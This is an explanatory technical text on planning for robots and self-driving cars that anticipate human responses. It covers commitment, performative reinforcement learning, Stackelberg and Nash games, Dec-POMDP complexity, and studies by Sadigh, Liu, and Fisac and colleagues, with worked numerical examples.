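All of these people react to something that has happened, or to a plan that the robot then carries out. A person may also act on what the robot *would* do. Imagine a road that narrows to one lane, with a robot car that has right of way and a driver approaching from the side. The driver either pushes in or waits. If the driver pushes in, the robot either yields or holds its course. The rewards, again invented, are:

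| | Robot's reward | Driver's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Driver waits | 5 | 0 |
| Driver pushes in, robot yields | 0 | 5 |
| Driver pushes in, robot holds course | −10 | −10 |

A planner would normally solve this by working backwards from the end. Once the driver has pushed in, the robot gets 0 from yielding and −10 from holding, so it yields. A driver who can figure this out will push in, since the driver then gets 5 instead of 0, and the robot gets 0.

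Now suppose that the manufacturer fixes the robot's policy in advance so that it always holds its course, and that drivers know this. A driver who pushes in now loses 10, so the driver waits and the robot gets 5. Drivers make mistakes, so let e be the probability that one pushes in anyway. The robot's expected utility is then 5(1 − e) − 10e, or 5 − 15e, and committing is better than yielding as long as e is less than a third.

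However, a collision penalty of only twice the robot's gain from an uninterrupted drive is far too low. If the penalty is 1,000, the commitment is worth 5 − 1,005e, which is positive only when e is below about 0.5%. Even 600 encounters without a mistaken push would only just rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence. The noisily rational model isn't very reassuring either, because its estimate of e depends heavily on β. If the driver's own rewards stay as they are in the table, e is 0.005% when β is 1, and the commitment is worth almost the full 5. When β is ½, e is 0.67% and the commitment is worth −1.7. The commitment also doesn't deter a driver who hasn't noticed the robot or has never heard of its policy.

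### A different MDP for every policy

The driver at the narrowing moves first and chooses based on what the robot's policy would do next. Adding history to the state doesn't help, because a robot that will yield and one that will hold have identical histories when the driver decides, yet the driver treats them differently. The human policy is therefore π_H(u_H | x, u_R; π_R), which takes the robot's whole policy as an input. The planner needs the averaged table to choose π_R, but can't fill in the table until π_R is fixed.

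*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) generalizes this situation. Each policy π induces its own MDP, M(π), and every policy has a value in each of these MDPs. The table below lists these values for the narrowing, with the original collision cost of 10 and e at 2%. Columns show what drivers expect the robot to do, and rows show what it does.

| | Drivers expect the robot to yield | Drivers expect the robot to hold |
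|---|---|---|
| Robot yields | 0 | 4.9 |
| Robot holds | −10 | 4.7 |

Yielding earns more in both columns, so an engineer who records drivers, fits a model to them and plans against that model will choose to yield, whichever kind of driver was recorded. But if drivers know the robot's policy, their expectations will be correct, and only two of the cells still apply. In those cells, holding earns 4.7 and yielding earns 0.

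Mandal and colleagues define two targets. A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest value when each policy is evaluated in the MDP it induces, which here means holding. A *performatively stable* policy is one that no other policy beats in the MDP that the stable policy induces, which here means yielding. Ordinary engineering practice tends to end up at the stable policy. Suppose a fleet of robots starts by holding its course and earns 4.7 per encounter. Its engineers retrain it on the resulting data and find that yielding to the occasional mistaken push would earn 4.9. The new policy does earn 4.9 until drivers learn that the robots yield, after which it earns nothing. Retraining again won't bring the old policy back, because holding is worth −10 in the latest data.

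Sometimes the best policy has to take an action with a lower reward. Mandal and colleagues give an example with one state and two actions, *a* and *b*, whose rewards depend on how often the policy uses *a*. If it never uses *a*, both actions have a reward of 0.5. If it uses *a* one time in four, then with one choice of their sensitivity parameter, *a* gives 0.45 and *b* gives 0.55, for an average of 0.525. A learner that treated those two rewards as fixed would stop using *a*, and the reward for *b* would then fall to 0.5.

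Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment changes smoothly enough as the policy changes and the learner's objective includes a large enough penalty that favours spreading out its behaviour. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier methods all aimed for stable policies, which can be suboptimal. Its examples include driverless cars as leaders and pedestrians as followers.

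People who always choose their best response are unlikely to respond smoothly to changes in the robot's policy. At the narrowing, a perfectly rational driver pushes in if the robot's probability of holding its course is just under a third and waits if it is just over, so a tiny change in the robot's policy can reverse what the driver does. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) notes that without smoothness there may be no stable deterministic policy, and asks whether a robot could achieve stability by drawing its policy at random from a mixture at the start of each episode. Some mixture always passes a weaker, local test of stability, which weighs possible improvements by how often the deployed policies visit each state. The full test compares the mixture with every alternative policy, including ones that would spend their time in quite different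 states, and Mandal constructs a case where every mixture fails it by a fixed margin.

Under these definitions, people's behaviour changes immediately. In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024), each new environment depends on both the previous one and the policy just deployed, which is closer to how drivers would learn about a new kind of car. If drivers' expectations follow a known rule and depend only on what they have seen, the planner can add those expectations to the state. The problem is then a single MDP again, but it covers months of encounters instead of a few seconds.

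### Why replanning undoes a commitment

The methods that solve MDPs backwards rely on Richard Bellman's principle of optimality: the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from the state the agent has reached. This is also why replanning is normally harmless. If nothing unexpected has happened, a robot that recalculates halfway through finds the rest of the same plan.

The robot at the narrowing violates this principle. Its best plan before the driver moves is to hold whatever the driver does, but once the driver pushes in, its best plan is to yield. If it replanned ten times a second, it would therefore abandon its commitment as soon as the driver pushed in, and a driver who knew this would push in.

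Control theorists have studied this question in leader-follower games, also called Stackelberg games, where a leader announces a strategy and a follower responds to it. Cruz (1975), in *Survey of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibrium Strategies in Dynamic Games*, reports that the principle of optimality holds for the follower but not, in general, for the leader. The follower faces an ordinary optimisation problem as long as the leader keeps to the announced strategy. Cruz credits the result to Simaan and Cruz (1973), in *Additional aspects of the Stackelberg strategy in nonzero-sum games*, which uses a two-stage game to illustrate the leader's difficulties. A leader who can revise the strategy at each stage might carry out only the first part of each plan before replacing it.

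The leader can restore the principle by working backwards from the end and considering, at each stage, only strategies that it will still want to follow at the next stage. Cruz calls the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium strategy*. It is easier to compute than the original strategy, and the leader has no reason to abandon it later. At the narrowing, though, a robot using this strategy yields, and so forgoes the 4.7 that it would have earned with a binding commitment.

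Economists reached the same conclusion about governments. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) describe a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. Once houses are there, the government's best choice is to pay for dams and levees, and people build because they foresee this. Kydland and Prescott argue that optimal control, the branch of mathematics behind most robot planning, suits such problems only if people's expectations don't vary with the government's policy.

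Their derivation shows what the step-by-step planner leaves out. Adapted to a person who moves first and a robot that moves second, let the person choose u_H = g(u_R), where u_R is the robot action that the person correctly expects. If both actions vary smoothly, like speeds, the two ways of choosing u_R lead to different conditions:

Robot decides after the person has moved: ∂R_R/∂u_R = 0

Robot decides in advance and is bound by it: ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(dg/du_R) = 0

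The extra term is the effect of the robot's later action on the person's earlier one, multiplied by the effect of that earlier action on the robot's reward. It is zero if the person doesn't anticipate the robot, or if the robot's reward doesn't depend on what the person does. In either case the robot loses nothing by treating the person as part of the environment. A longer planning horizon doesn't remove the term. Kydland and Prescott stress that their policymaker considers the entire future at every step, as the robot did when it worked backwards from the end of the game.

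### Models that keep both agents

When the person can't be treated as part of the environment, the planner needs a model with two decision-makers. The broadest such model is a *stochastic game*, an MDP in which both agents' actions determine the next state and each agent has its own reward. Sadigh describes human-robot interaction as a stochastic game with partial information, meaning that neither agent sees everything. Both see the physical state, but each knows only its own reward parameters. A solution is a pair of policies, usually a Nash equilibrium, and a game may have several. Sadigh then drops this formulation because solving the game takes too much computation and people don't solve games in everyday tasks.

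In a *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP, both agents share one reward but each sees only its own observations. For example, a person and a robot might carry a wardrobe downstairs, each seeing only one end of it and unable to talk to the other. Each agent's policy must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might receive. With two possible observations and two actions, there are 7 such sequences over three steps, so each agent has 2⁷, or 128, possible policies. Over ten steps, each has 2¹⁰²³. A lone agent in a POMDP has as many policies, but it can summarise its history as a belief about the state. An agent in a Dec-POMDP must also allow for what its partner has seen, since that determines what the partner will do.

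*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proves how hard it is to decide whether any choice of policies reaches a given expected total reward within a fixed number of steps, fewer than the number of states. For an MDP, this can be decided in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. For a POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. For a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents, it is complete for NEXP, a class that provably contains problems with no polynomial-time solution. The Dec-POMDP result holds even if the agents' observations would together reveal the whole state. An earlier conference version, by Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, had left that case open for two agents,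 as with one robot and one person.

The theorem concerns exact solutions in the worst case, for a planner that chooses *both* agents' policies, whereas a robot's designer chooses only one. It therefore does not prove that planning around humans is intractable, although people sometimes cite it as proof. The robot's problem becomes a POMDP if the person's policy is known, and an MDP if both agents see the full state and share a reward. The theorem also does not settle how hard it is to find an equilibrium between a robot and a driver with different goals, because an equilibrium need not be the best pair of policies for anyone.

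Without a limit on the number of steps, exact solutions are impossible to compute in general, but *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) gives a method that comes within any chosen distance of the optimum in finite time. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that the difficulty falls to that of NP, the class that contains many familiar scheduling and routing problems, if the agents' observations together reveal the state and neither agent affects how the other's part of the world changes or what the other sees. Two robots searching separate buildings might meet these conditions, but a robot and a person in the same corridor would not.

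What the person and the robot each know can matter more than how many agents there are. In an *assistance game*, they share a reward, but only the person knows the goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) explains that this game reduces to a POMDP because the person has seen everything the robot has and can work out what it believes. The reduction still requires the person's whole policy, since what the robot should infer from an action depends on what the person would have done under a different goal. If the robot also knows the goal, one planner can choose both agents' actions as if they were a single agent, though this helps only if the person follows the plan.

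Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi introduced the *interactive POMDP* in 2005. It keeps the robot's point of view instead of solving for both agents at once. The robot holds beliefs about the physical state and about how the person decides, including the person's beliefs about the robot. Those may include beliefs about the robot's beliefs, and so on, so in practice the modeller has to limit the number of levels. At the lowest level, an agent treats the other's actions as random, with fixed probabilities, and averages over them, exactly as in an MDP with a fixed human policy. One level up, the robot plans around a person who thinks about the robot in that way. The number of levels a robot needs depends on how deeply the people around it actually reason.

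## What if the person simply responds to the robot's plan?

One way to keep the calculation manageable is to assume that people choose a good response to the robot's actions without trying to change what the robot does. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a common approach of this kind, in which engineers model a person's reward and then choose robot actions that steer the person's behaviour. Dragan sets out three versions of the assumption, which differ in whether the person shares the robot's reward and how far ahead the person looks.

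### A partner who wants the same thing

The easiest case is a person who has the same reward as the robot, r_H = r_R, when both of them know it. The robot can then plan for two:

choose **u_R** and **u_H** together to maximise R_R(x⁰, **u_R**, **u_H**)

A joint plan sets the person's actions as well as the robot's, as if the robot controlled the person's arms and legs. People rarely follow such a plan for long, because they may want something slightly different, not know that the robot shares their goal, or choose badly. The robot therefore computes a new joint plan from wherever the person has actually gone.

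Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested how well this works in *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*. They recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196, after excluding 32 who failed attention checks and 6 because of an experimental error. Each person controlled a cartoon figure and worked with a robot figure to clear five or six circles as quickly as possible. Either partner could clear an orange circle alone by reaching it, but a cyan circle needed both at once, so whoever arrived first had to wait. The two moved at the same speed and couldn't communicate. Dividing up the circles is a two-person version of the travelling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of stops.

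All three robots in the study began with the best joint plan and assumed that the person would follow it. They differed in when they gave it up:

- The *Fixed* robot kept to its half of the plan unless the plan became impossible, for instance because the person had already cleared its next circle.
- The *Reactive* robot made a new joint plan each time the person reached a circle.
- The *Predictive* robot made a new joint plan while the person was still on the way.

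For half of the participants, the Predictive robot received the person's goal as soon as the person clicked on a circle. For the other half, it had to infer the goal from the figure's movement. It started with a probability for each circle and updated these probabilities at every step by Bayes' rule, using the noisily rational model, so a step towards a circle raised that circle's probability. Liu and colleagues made the human figure move along a curve, partly so that the robot would make mistakes. The robot had the wrong goal 27% of the time on average, and 41% of the time on the hardest layout.

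| Comparison | Time saved per layout | Higher rating, on a 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive over Fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Predictive (guessing) over Reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Predictive (given the goal) over Reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |

Much of the waste came from both partners heading for the same orange circle. This happened 18.1% of the time with the Fixed robot, 14.6% with the Reactive one, 8.6% with the guessing robot and 1.5% with the robot that received the goal. The guessing robot was wrong a quarter of the time, but this added only about a third of a second compared with perfect knowledge.

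It is a little surprising that any of these robots did well, since they all assumed the person would behave optimally from then on. Liu and colleagues think replanning is the main reason. A wrong assumption about the person matters only until the robot replans, and each new plan is the best one still open to the team. They also suggest that people expect a partner to adapt in this way, so the robot's new plan is often the one the person had in mind.

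The study is better evidence for replanning than for the perfect-collaborator model, because no robot in it used a different model of what people do next. The task was also forgiving, since a robot that set off for the wrong circle could turn round and the clock stopped while people were choosing. Liu and colleagues picked 15 layouts where simulations predicted clear differences between the Reactive and Predictive robots, some in favour of each, so the savings might be smaller on layouts chosen at random. They also note that people tend to prefer a robot that takes the lead when a factory has scheduled the work in advance.

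The model fails badly when the person's interests differ from the robot's. In the merging example, a planner that assumed the driver shared the car's reward would conclude that every driver brakes, and it would merge in front of all of them. Replanning helps little once the car is in the gap.

### A partner who doesn't look ahead

People who do share the robot's goal may still pursue it one step at a time. When someone hands you a mug, you take it in whatever way is comfortable, and only at the shelf do you find that your wrist is the wrong way round. Dragan models this person as choosing the action that looks best at the moment:

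g(u_Rᵗ) = the action u_Hᵗ that maximises r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ)

The function g gives the person's response to the robot. The robot still looks ahead, and it puts this response into its own objective:

choose **u_R** to maximise R_R(x⁰, **u_R**, g(**u_R**))

The person's actions are no longer among the robot's choices. Suppose a robot can hold a mug by the base, leaving the handle free, or by the handle. The discomfort scores below are invented.

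| Robot holds the mug by | Person takes it by | Discomfort at the handover | Discomfort at the shelf | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The base | The handle | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| The base | The body | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| The handle | The body | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |

A robot that assumes a perfect collaborator holds the base, because it expects the person to take the body, for a total of 3. The short-sighted person takes the handle because it is more comfortable at that moment, and the total is 7. If the robot holds the handle instead, the person has to take the body and the total is 3.5. That is slightly worse than the ideal of 3, but it doesn't require the person to think ahead.

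The robots in the route-planning study recovered by replanning, but this one can't, because its part is over when it lets go of the mug. It should hold the handle even if it is unsure that the person is short-sighted. If the person would take a free handle with probability p, holding the base leads to an average total discomfort of 3 + 4p, which is more than the 3.5 from holding the handle whenever p is above 0.125. The noisily rational model, applied to the discomfort at the handover alone, gives a p of 0.73.

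Dragan summarises a study in which people took an object from a real robot and placed it at a goal position. The robot's reward was the person's comfort, both at the handover and at the goal. The robot held the object in a way that limited which grasps were within easy reach, so that the most comfortable one at the handover was also close to the best overall. People's choices shifted as intended, to grasps that were also comfortable at the goal.

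The robot needs a formula for comfort, and in this study the researchers made one up. In a later paper, *Learning Human Ergonomic Preferences for Handovers*, Bestick, Pandya and colleagues say that they had "simply written down" a cost that seemed reasonable, and that this had always worried them. The cost might be wrong for the average person, and people differ, especially if age or injury limits how they move. In the later paper, they model discomfort as the squared distance of the arm's joints from a neutral pose, with a separate weight for each joint. The robot estimates the pose and the weights from the grasps a person chooses.

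An error in that formula could easily make a person look short-sighted. Someone who takes the mug by the handle may not have thought about the shelf, or may have thought about it and not mind turning the mug round. Covering the handle helps the first person but slightly inconveniences the second, and the robot can't tell from the grasp alone which one it is working with.

### A driver with somewhere else to be

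Other drivers on the road are trying to reach their own destinations, and they have no reason to care about the robot's reward. The third model, which Sadigh and colleagues introduced for driving, therefore gives the person a separate reward, R_H. The driver looks over the same horizon as the robot, takes the robot's plan as given, and chooses the best response:

g(**u_R**) = the sequence **u_H** that maximises R_H(x⁰, **u_R**, **u_H**)

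choose **u_R** to maximise R_R(x⁰, **u_R**, g(**u_R**))

The second line is the same as for the handover, and only the source of g has changed. This is a *nested* optimisation, because the robot has to solve the driver's problem for each candidate plan before it can evaluate that plan, and it may need to try many plans to find a good one.

Control engineers call a machine *underactuated* when it has fewer motors than ways of moving. A crane is underactuated because its operator can drive the trolley but not the load, which swings on its cable. A good operator moves the trolley so that the load comes to rest in the right place. Sadigh treats the robot car and the human driver as one underactuated system. The robot controls its own steering and acceleration directly, but it can affect the driver's steering and acceleration only through how the driver responds to it. The crane operator can predict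 the load's swing with a formula from physics, whereas the robot has to solve an optimisation problem to predict the driver's response.

The robot also needs R_H. Sadigh used *inverse reinforcement learning*, which works backwards from what people do to a reward that would explain it. The driver's reward was a weighted sum of features:

- distance from the edges of the road
- distance from the middle of the lane
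- speed, compared with the limit
- heading, compared with the direction of the road
- closeness to the other car, measured by a bell-shaped penalty stretched along that car's heading

A computer then searched for the weights that made the recorded driving most probable under the noisily rational model. All the recordings came from one person driving in a simulator among cars that followed set routes.

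The planner uses the weights from this calculation but leaves out the noise. It assumes that the driver will take the most probable course, like the perfectly rational driver in the merge. Sadigh lists probabilistic prediction among the improvements needed before such a car could drive on real roads.

### Two speeds

A small example with one number for each car shows what the nesting is worth. Say a driver wants to travel at 30 metres per second but also dislikes going at a different speed from the robot car just ahead. The robot car would like to travel at 28, and its designers have also rewarded it for getting the driver down to 20:

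R_H = −(u_H − 30)² − (u_H − u_R)²

R_R = −(u_R − 28)² − (u_H − 20)²

The driver's reward is highest halfway between 30 and the robot's speed, so the best response is g(u_R) = (30 + u_R)/2.

A robot that treats the driver's speed as fixed can only improve the first part of its own reward, so it drives at 28. The driver settles at 29, and the robot's utility is −(0)² − (9)², or −81. A robot that plans for the response puts (30 + u_R)/2 in place of u_H and maximises

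−(u_R − 28)² − (u_R/2 − 5)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives 2.5u_R = 61, so u_R is 24.4. The driver slows to 27.2, and the robot's utility is −(3.6)² − (7.2)², or −64.8.

| How the robot plans | Driver's speed it expects | Robot's speed | Driver's actual speed | Robot's utility | Driver's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's speed is fixed, at 29 | 29 | 28 | 29 | −81 | −2 |
| Driver shares the robot's reward | 20 | 28 | 29 | −81 | −2 |
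| Driver best-responds | 27.2 | 24.4 | 27.2 | −64.8 | −15.7 |

The perfect-collaborator model does no better here than ignoring the driver's response. Under this model, the driver drops to 20 out of goodwill, so the robot has no reason to slow down. Replanning doesn't help either, because the robot's best reply to any fixed u_H is still 28.

The robot gains 16.2 by driving at a speed that R_R penalizes in order to move the driver, who ends up worse off. R_R doesn't include the driver's loss, so a designer who wants a courteous car has to add a term for it.

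### How the robot finds its plan

When each car's plan is a single speed, we can write the driver's response as a formula and substitute it. Real plans have more numbers. With steering and acceleration at each of five time steps, the driver's response has ten numbers, and each may depend on all ten of the robot's. There is no formula for that response, so we have to find it by searching.

The robot could change each of its ten numbers slightly, solve the driver's problem again each time, and see whether its own reward went up. That takes ten extra searches for every small improvement to the plan. Sadigh's method needs only the search for the current plan, then uses calculus to work out how changing each number would affect the robot's reward.

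By the chain rule, the slope of the robot's reward has the same two parts as in Kydland and Prescott's condition, a direct effect and an effect through the other party, here the driver:

dR_R/d**u_R** = ∂R_R/∂**u_R** + (∂R_R/∂**u_H**)(∂g/∂**u_R**)

A computer can work out the two derivatives of R_R easily, because the designers wrote R_R down. The difficult part is ∂g/∂**u_R**, the change in the driver's best response when the robot's plan changes. To get it, Sadigh uses the fact that the driver is at a peak of R_H. At the top of a smooth hill the ground is level, so

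∂R_H/∂**u_H** = 0, at **u_H** = g(**u_R**)

This holds for every plan the robot might choose, since the driver moves to the new peak each time. The left-hand side therefore stays at zero as **u_R** changes, and so its own derivative with respect to **u_R** must be zero as well. The robot's plan affects it both directly and by moving g, which gives two terms:

(∂²R_H/∂**u_H**²)(∂g/∂**u_R**) + ∂²R_H/∂**u_H**∂**u_R** = 0

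Rearranging gives the missing piece:

∂g/∂**u_R** = −[∂²R_H/∂**u_H**²]⁻¹ (∂²R_H/∂**u_H**∂**u_R**)

Mathematicians call this step *implicit differentiation* because it finds the slope of g without a formula for g. The matrix in square brackets measures how sharply the driver's reward curves around its peak, and the last factor measures how much a change in the robot's plan changes the reward's slope at that peak.

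In the two-speed example, the curvature is −4 and the tilt is 2, so the slope is −(2/−4), or ½, which matches the slope of (30 + u_R)/2. At 28 metres per second, the direct effect on the robot's reward is zero and the effect through the driver is −18 × ½, or −9. The total is negative, so the robot should slow down. At 24.4 metres per second, the two effects are 7.2 and −7.2, so they cancel and the search stops.

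The curvature also shows which drivers are worth trying to influence. If this driver cared nine times as much about reaching 30, the curvature would be −20 and the slope 0.1. The robot's best speed would be about 27, and the robot would gain less than one point by planning for the driver's response.

Sadigh feeds the gradient to L-BFGS, a standard hill-climbing method, and the car replans after each step. The thesis describes this as close to real time, but speed is still a difficulty for the approach in general, according to *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey that covers many such planners.

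The derivation relies on the driver's reward being smooth with a single peak nearby, but sometimes there are two. At a merge, a driver might do well by braking early or by accelerating past, and badly by anything in between. As the robot edges over, the peak for braking may rise above the peak for accelerating, and the driver's best response then jumps to braking. The formula for the slope doesn't capture this jump, because it only describes how a driver who is going to accelerate past would adjust the acceleration. A hill-climbing planner that starts from there may therefore never reach the plan in which the robot moves over another half-metre and the driver yields. Starting the search from several different plans reduces the problem but takes more time.

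### Ten drivers in a simulator

Sadigh tested the planner on ten people who had held driving licences for at least two years. They used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car shown from above on a screen. In the control condition, the robot car's reward was for avoiding collisions and going fast. In the experimental conditions, the reward had an extra term for some effect on the driver. The optimisation produced the manoeuvres in the table below without anyone programming them.

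| Effect added to the robot car's reward | What the car did | Difference from the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Driver slows down | Merged in front of the driver | Lower squared speed: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver moves left, or right | Blocked two lanes so that the driver moved to the third | Position shifted as intended: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
| Driver crosses a junction first | Backed up slightly | More drivers went first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

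F compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, and χ² serves a similar purpose for who crossed first. In the lane scenario, follow-up tests found that people shifted left (p < 0.0001) when the car was rewarded for that and right (p < 0.001) when it had the opposite reward. These effects are large, and there is little doubt that the robot car changed what these people did. But the second figure in each bracket is far above ten because the same people drove repeatedly. The tiny p-values mean that the effects were consistent across those runs, but ten people are still not a good sample of drivers.

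Sadigh also plotted the path of a simulated driver who matched the planner's model exactly. Real drivers moved in the same direction as this ideal driver, but their speeds and positions differed, which is hardly surprising because the model came from one person's driving. The planner can therefore be useful without being accurate, at least when the aim is as broad as "slower" or "further left". To get into a gap with a metre to spare, the robot would also need to predict how much the driver will slow down or move over.

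The experiment doesn't show whether the robot needed the best-response model in particular, because it varied the robot's reward and didn't compare different models of the driver. The robot did need some model of how the driver would respond, since a forecast that ignores the robot's plan gives it no reason to merge in front of anyone. But a simpler rule, such as "drivers brake when a car cuts in", might have produced the same merge.

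Dragan describes the baseline differently, as a car that treats the person as an obstacle, and reports that the robot earned significantly more reward than this baseline. Sadigh and colleagues likewise say in their later journal paper that accounting for the driver's response is more efficient than treating the driver as a moving obstacle. Efficiency is a more practical benefit than the ability to push other drivers into the left lane. In *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, Sadigh also calls the resulting driving more assertive and, in many settings, safer. The tests on the ten drivers measured only whether people slowed down, changed position or went first, so they don't show whether the driving is safer.

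A single session is also weak evidence of what happens later. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had people meet a car with this kind of planner 36 times. The car slowed them at first, then lost much of its effect as they adapted.

### Does the driver know what the robot is about to do?

The function g takes the robot's whole plan as its input, so the driver in this model responds to actions that the robot hasn't taken yet. Sadigh assumes that the driver estimates the rest of the plan from what the robot has done so far, and then chooses the best response to that estimate. The planner treats this estimate as correct.

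In the two-speed example, suppose the robot has been travelling at 28 and the driver expects it to continue. The robot slows to 24.4, counting on the driver to slow to 27.2, but the driver stays at 29. The robot's utility is now −(3.6)² − (9)², or about −94, which is worse than the −81 it would have had by ignoring the driver's response. Planning for the response raises the robot's utility only if the driver anticipates at least 42% of the change in the robot's speed.

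The assumption is plausible for about a second, because a car can't move far sideways in that time and its first few centimetres of drift show fairly well where it is going. The driver also has to be looking, and it holds better if the robot moves smoothly and completes the manoeuvres it starts. Over five or ten seconds, a driver would have to guess the robot's intentions as well as its motion, and the model doesn't describe how people do that.

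This limits how far ahead the robot can usefully plan. Sadigh says that a car on real roads would need a longer planning horizon than the one in the simulator, but the further ahead the robot plans, the less likely the driver is to know the plan. As a compromise, the modelled driver could respond only to the part of the plan that is already visible and assume that the robot will then continue in a straight line. The robot would have less influence than the full model predicts, though much of that predicted influence may not have been real.

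A driver may see exactly what the robot intends and still not accept it. Sadigh says the model would not work well in adversarial situations. A driver who speeds up to close a gap is trying to change the robot's plan instead of responding to it. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) keeps the leader-follower structure but allows the roles to change during the encounter.

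## What if the person is also trying to influence the robot?

Fisac and colleagues call the driver in the best-response model a pure follower, because this driver accepts the robot's whole plan and never tries to change it. They argue that a planner can become too aggressive if it relies on people to make way.

A two-step version of the merge, with invented numbers, shows how much the assumption matters. The robot car plans to drift towards the gap now and move into it half a second later. The driver incurs a penalty of 1 for closing the gap, 3 for having the robot in front, and 100 for a collision.

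| Driver's choice | Driver's total if the robot merges regardless | Driver's total if the robot looks again first |
|---|---|---|
| Close the gap | −101 | −1 |
| Leave it open | −3 | −3 |

A driver who acts as a follower takes the merge as settled and leaves the gap open. A driver who knows that the robot will replan also knows that it won't merge into a closed gap. With β at 1, the noisily rational model gives a 0.88 probability that this second driver closes the gap. As in the earlier merge, getting in is worth 10 to the robot and staying out is worth 4. Starting to drift is therefore worth 10 if the driver is a follower, but only 4.7 if the driver knows the robot will replan.

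### A five-second game for a half-second planner

Fisac and colleagues treat driving as a game in which the robot and the person keep reacting to each other. Solving that game with realistic vehicle dynamics would take far too long, because the joint state of two cars has eight dimensions, and a grid with 20 values for each would have 25.6 billion states. They therefore split the planner into two levels.

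The upper level, or *strategic* planner, plans five seconds ahead in ten steps. It tracks only the distance between the cars along the road, their difference in speed and the robot's sideways position, which gives a grid of 73,831 states. A second version adds the human's sideways position and uses a coarser grid of 226,800 states.

At each step, the human sees the robot's current action but not the rest of its plan. The planner works backwards from the end of the five seconds, where the future values V_R and V_H are zero. For each state x, with x′ as the state that follows, it makes four calculations:

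1. The human's value for each pair of actions is Q_H(x, u_R, u_H) = r_H(x, u_R, u_H) + V_H(x′).
2. The noisily rational model turns these values into probabilities, with P(u_H | x, u_R) proportional to exp(Q_H).
3. The robot's value for each of its own actions is Q_R(x, u_R) = Σ P(u_H | x, u_R) [r_R(x, u_R, u_H) + V_R(x′)].
4. The robot chooses the action with the highest Q_R. That maximum becomes V_R(x), and the human's average Q_H under the same action becomes V_H(x).

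The modelled human can influence the robot because V_H(x′) in the first calculation already includes what the robot will do from the next state. For example, the human can close a gap to keep the robot out of it. The robot leads for only half a second at a time and can't commit to anything beyond that.

The lower level, or *tactical* planner, does the steering. It uses realistic dynamics but looks only half a second ahead, then adds the strategic value of the state it expects to reach:

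R_R = Σₜ r_R(xᵗ, u_Rᵗ, u_Hᵗ) + V_R(final state)

Fisac and colleagues computed V_R in advance and stored it in a table, so the tactical planner could look it up while driving. They compared the two-level planner with the tactical planner alone on a simulated two-lane highway.

| Manoeuvre | Tactical planner alone | Both levels |
|---|---|---|
| Merge, starting ahead of the human | Merges slowly | Merges quickly |
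| Merge, starting behind | Overtakes but doesn't merge | Overtakes and merges |
| Overtake, starting behind in the same lane | Accelerates, then brakes and stays behind | Overtakes |

In the overtaking test, one version reached 39.94 metres per second, almost 5 above its target speed. The version that tracked the human's sideways position drove up close behind to pressure the human into changing lanes, and went around the human only if that failed.

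To test whether a longer horizon explained the improvement, Fisac and colleagues extended the tactical planner to two seconds and started its search from several different paths. The planner became too slow to run in real time, and the robot still didn't overtake. When the simulated human held a steady 24 metres per second, the robot had to brake abruptly, because at every step it predicted that the human would speed up out of its way.

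They also restored the term from the best-response derivation that measures the robot's effect on the driver's plan. In the harder merge, both two-level cars then pulled across before passing the human, and collided. This supports the objection to the pure-follower model, although leaving the term out made no difference in some other situations.

The human in all of these tests was simulated. It optimised over a short horizon and correctly predicted the robot's next half-second, so the tests are weak evidence about drivers who set out to influence the robot. "Success" meant getting in front, and the robot's reward included a preference for being there. The result also depended on β, as the robot overtook when β was 1 but stayed behind when β was below 0.3. We can't determine from the simulations which value suits real drivers.

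### Two cars at a junction

In this game the robot moves first within every half-second, which is hard to justify when two cars reach a junction together. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) treats the drivers symmetrically because it is often unclear who should lead. One driver responds to the other, who readjusts, and so on until neither can gain by changing its own policy alone. This pair of policies is called a *Nash equilibrium*.

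Suppose each car gets 5 for going first and 2 for going second. Each gets 0 if both wait and −50 if both go. In the table, car A's reward is listed first.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −50, −50 | 5, 2 |
| A waits | 2, 5 | 0, 0 |

"A goes, B waits" is an equilibrium, because A would drop from 5 to 0 by waiting and B would drop from 2 to −50 by going. "B goes, A waits" is an equilibrium for the same reasons.

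There is also a *mixed* equilibrium, in which each car chooses at random. If the other car goes with probability q, going is worth 5(1 − q) − 50q and waiting is worth 2q. The two are equal when q is 5/57, or 0.088. Both cars then wait 83% of the time, exactly one goes 16% of the time, and they collide about once in 130 encounters. Each gets 0.18 on average, much less than the 2 it would get if the other always went first.

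Either pure equilibrium would be better for both cars, provided they expect the same one.

| A expects | B expects | What happens | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | A first | A goes, B waits | 5, 2 |
| B first | B first | B goes, A waits | 2, 5 |
| A first | B first | Both go | −50, −50 |
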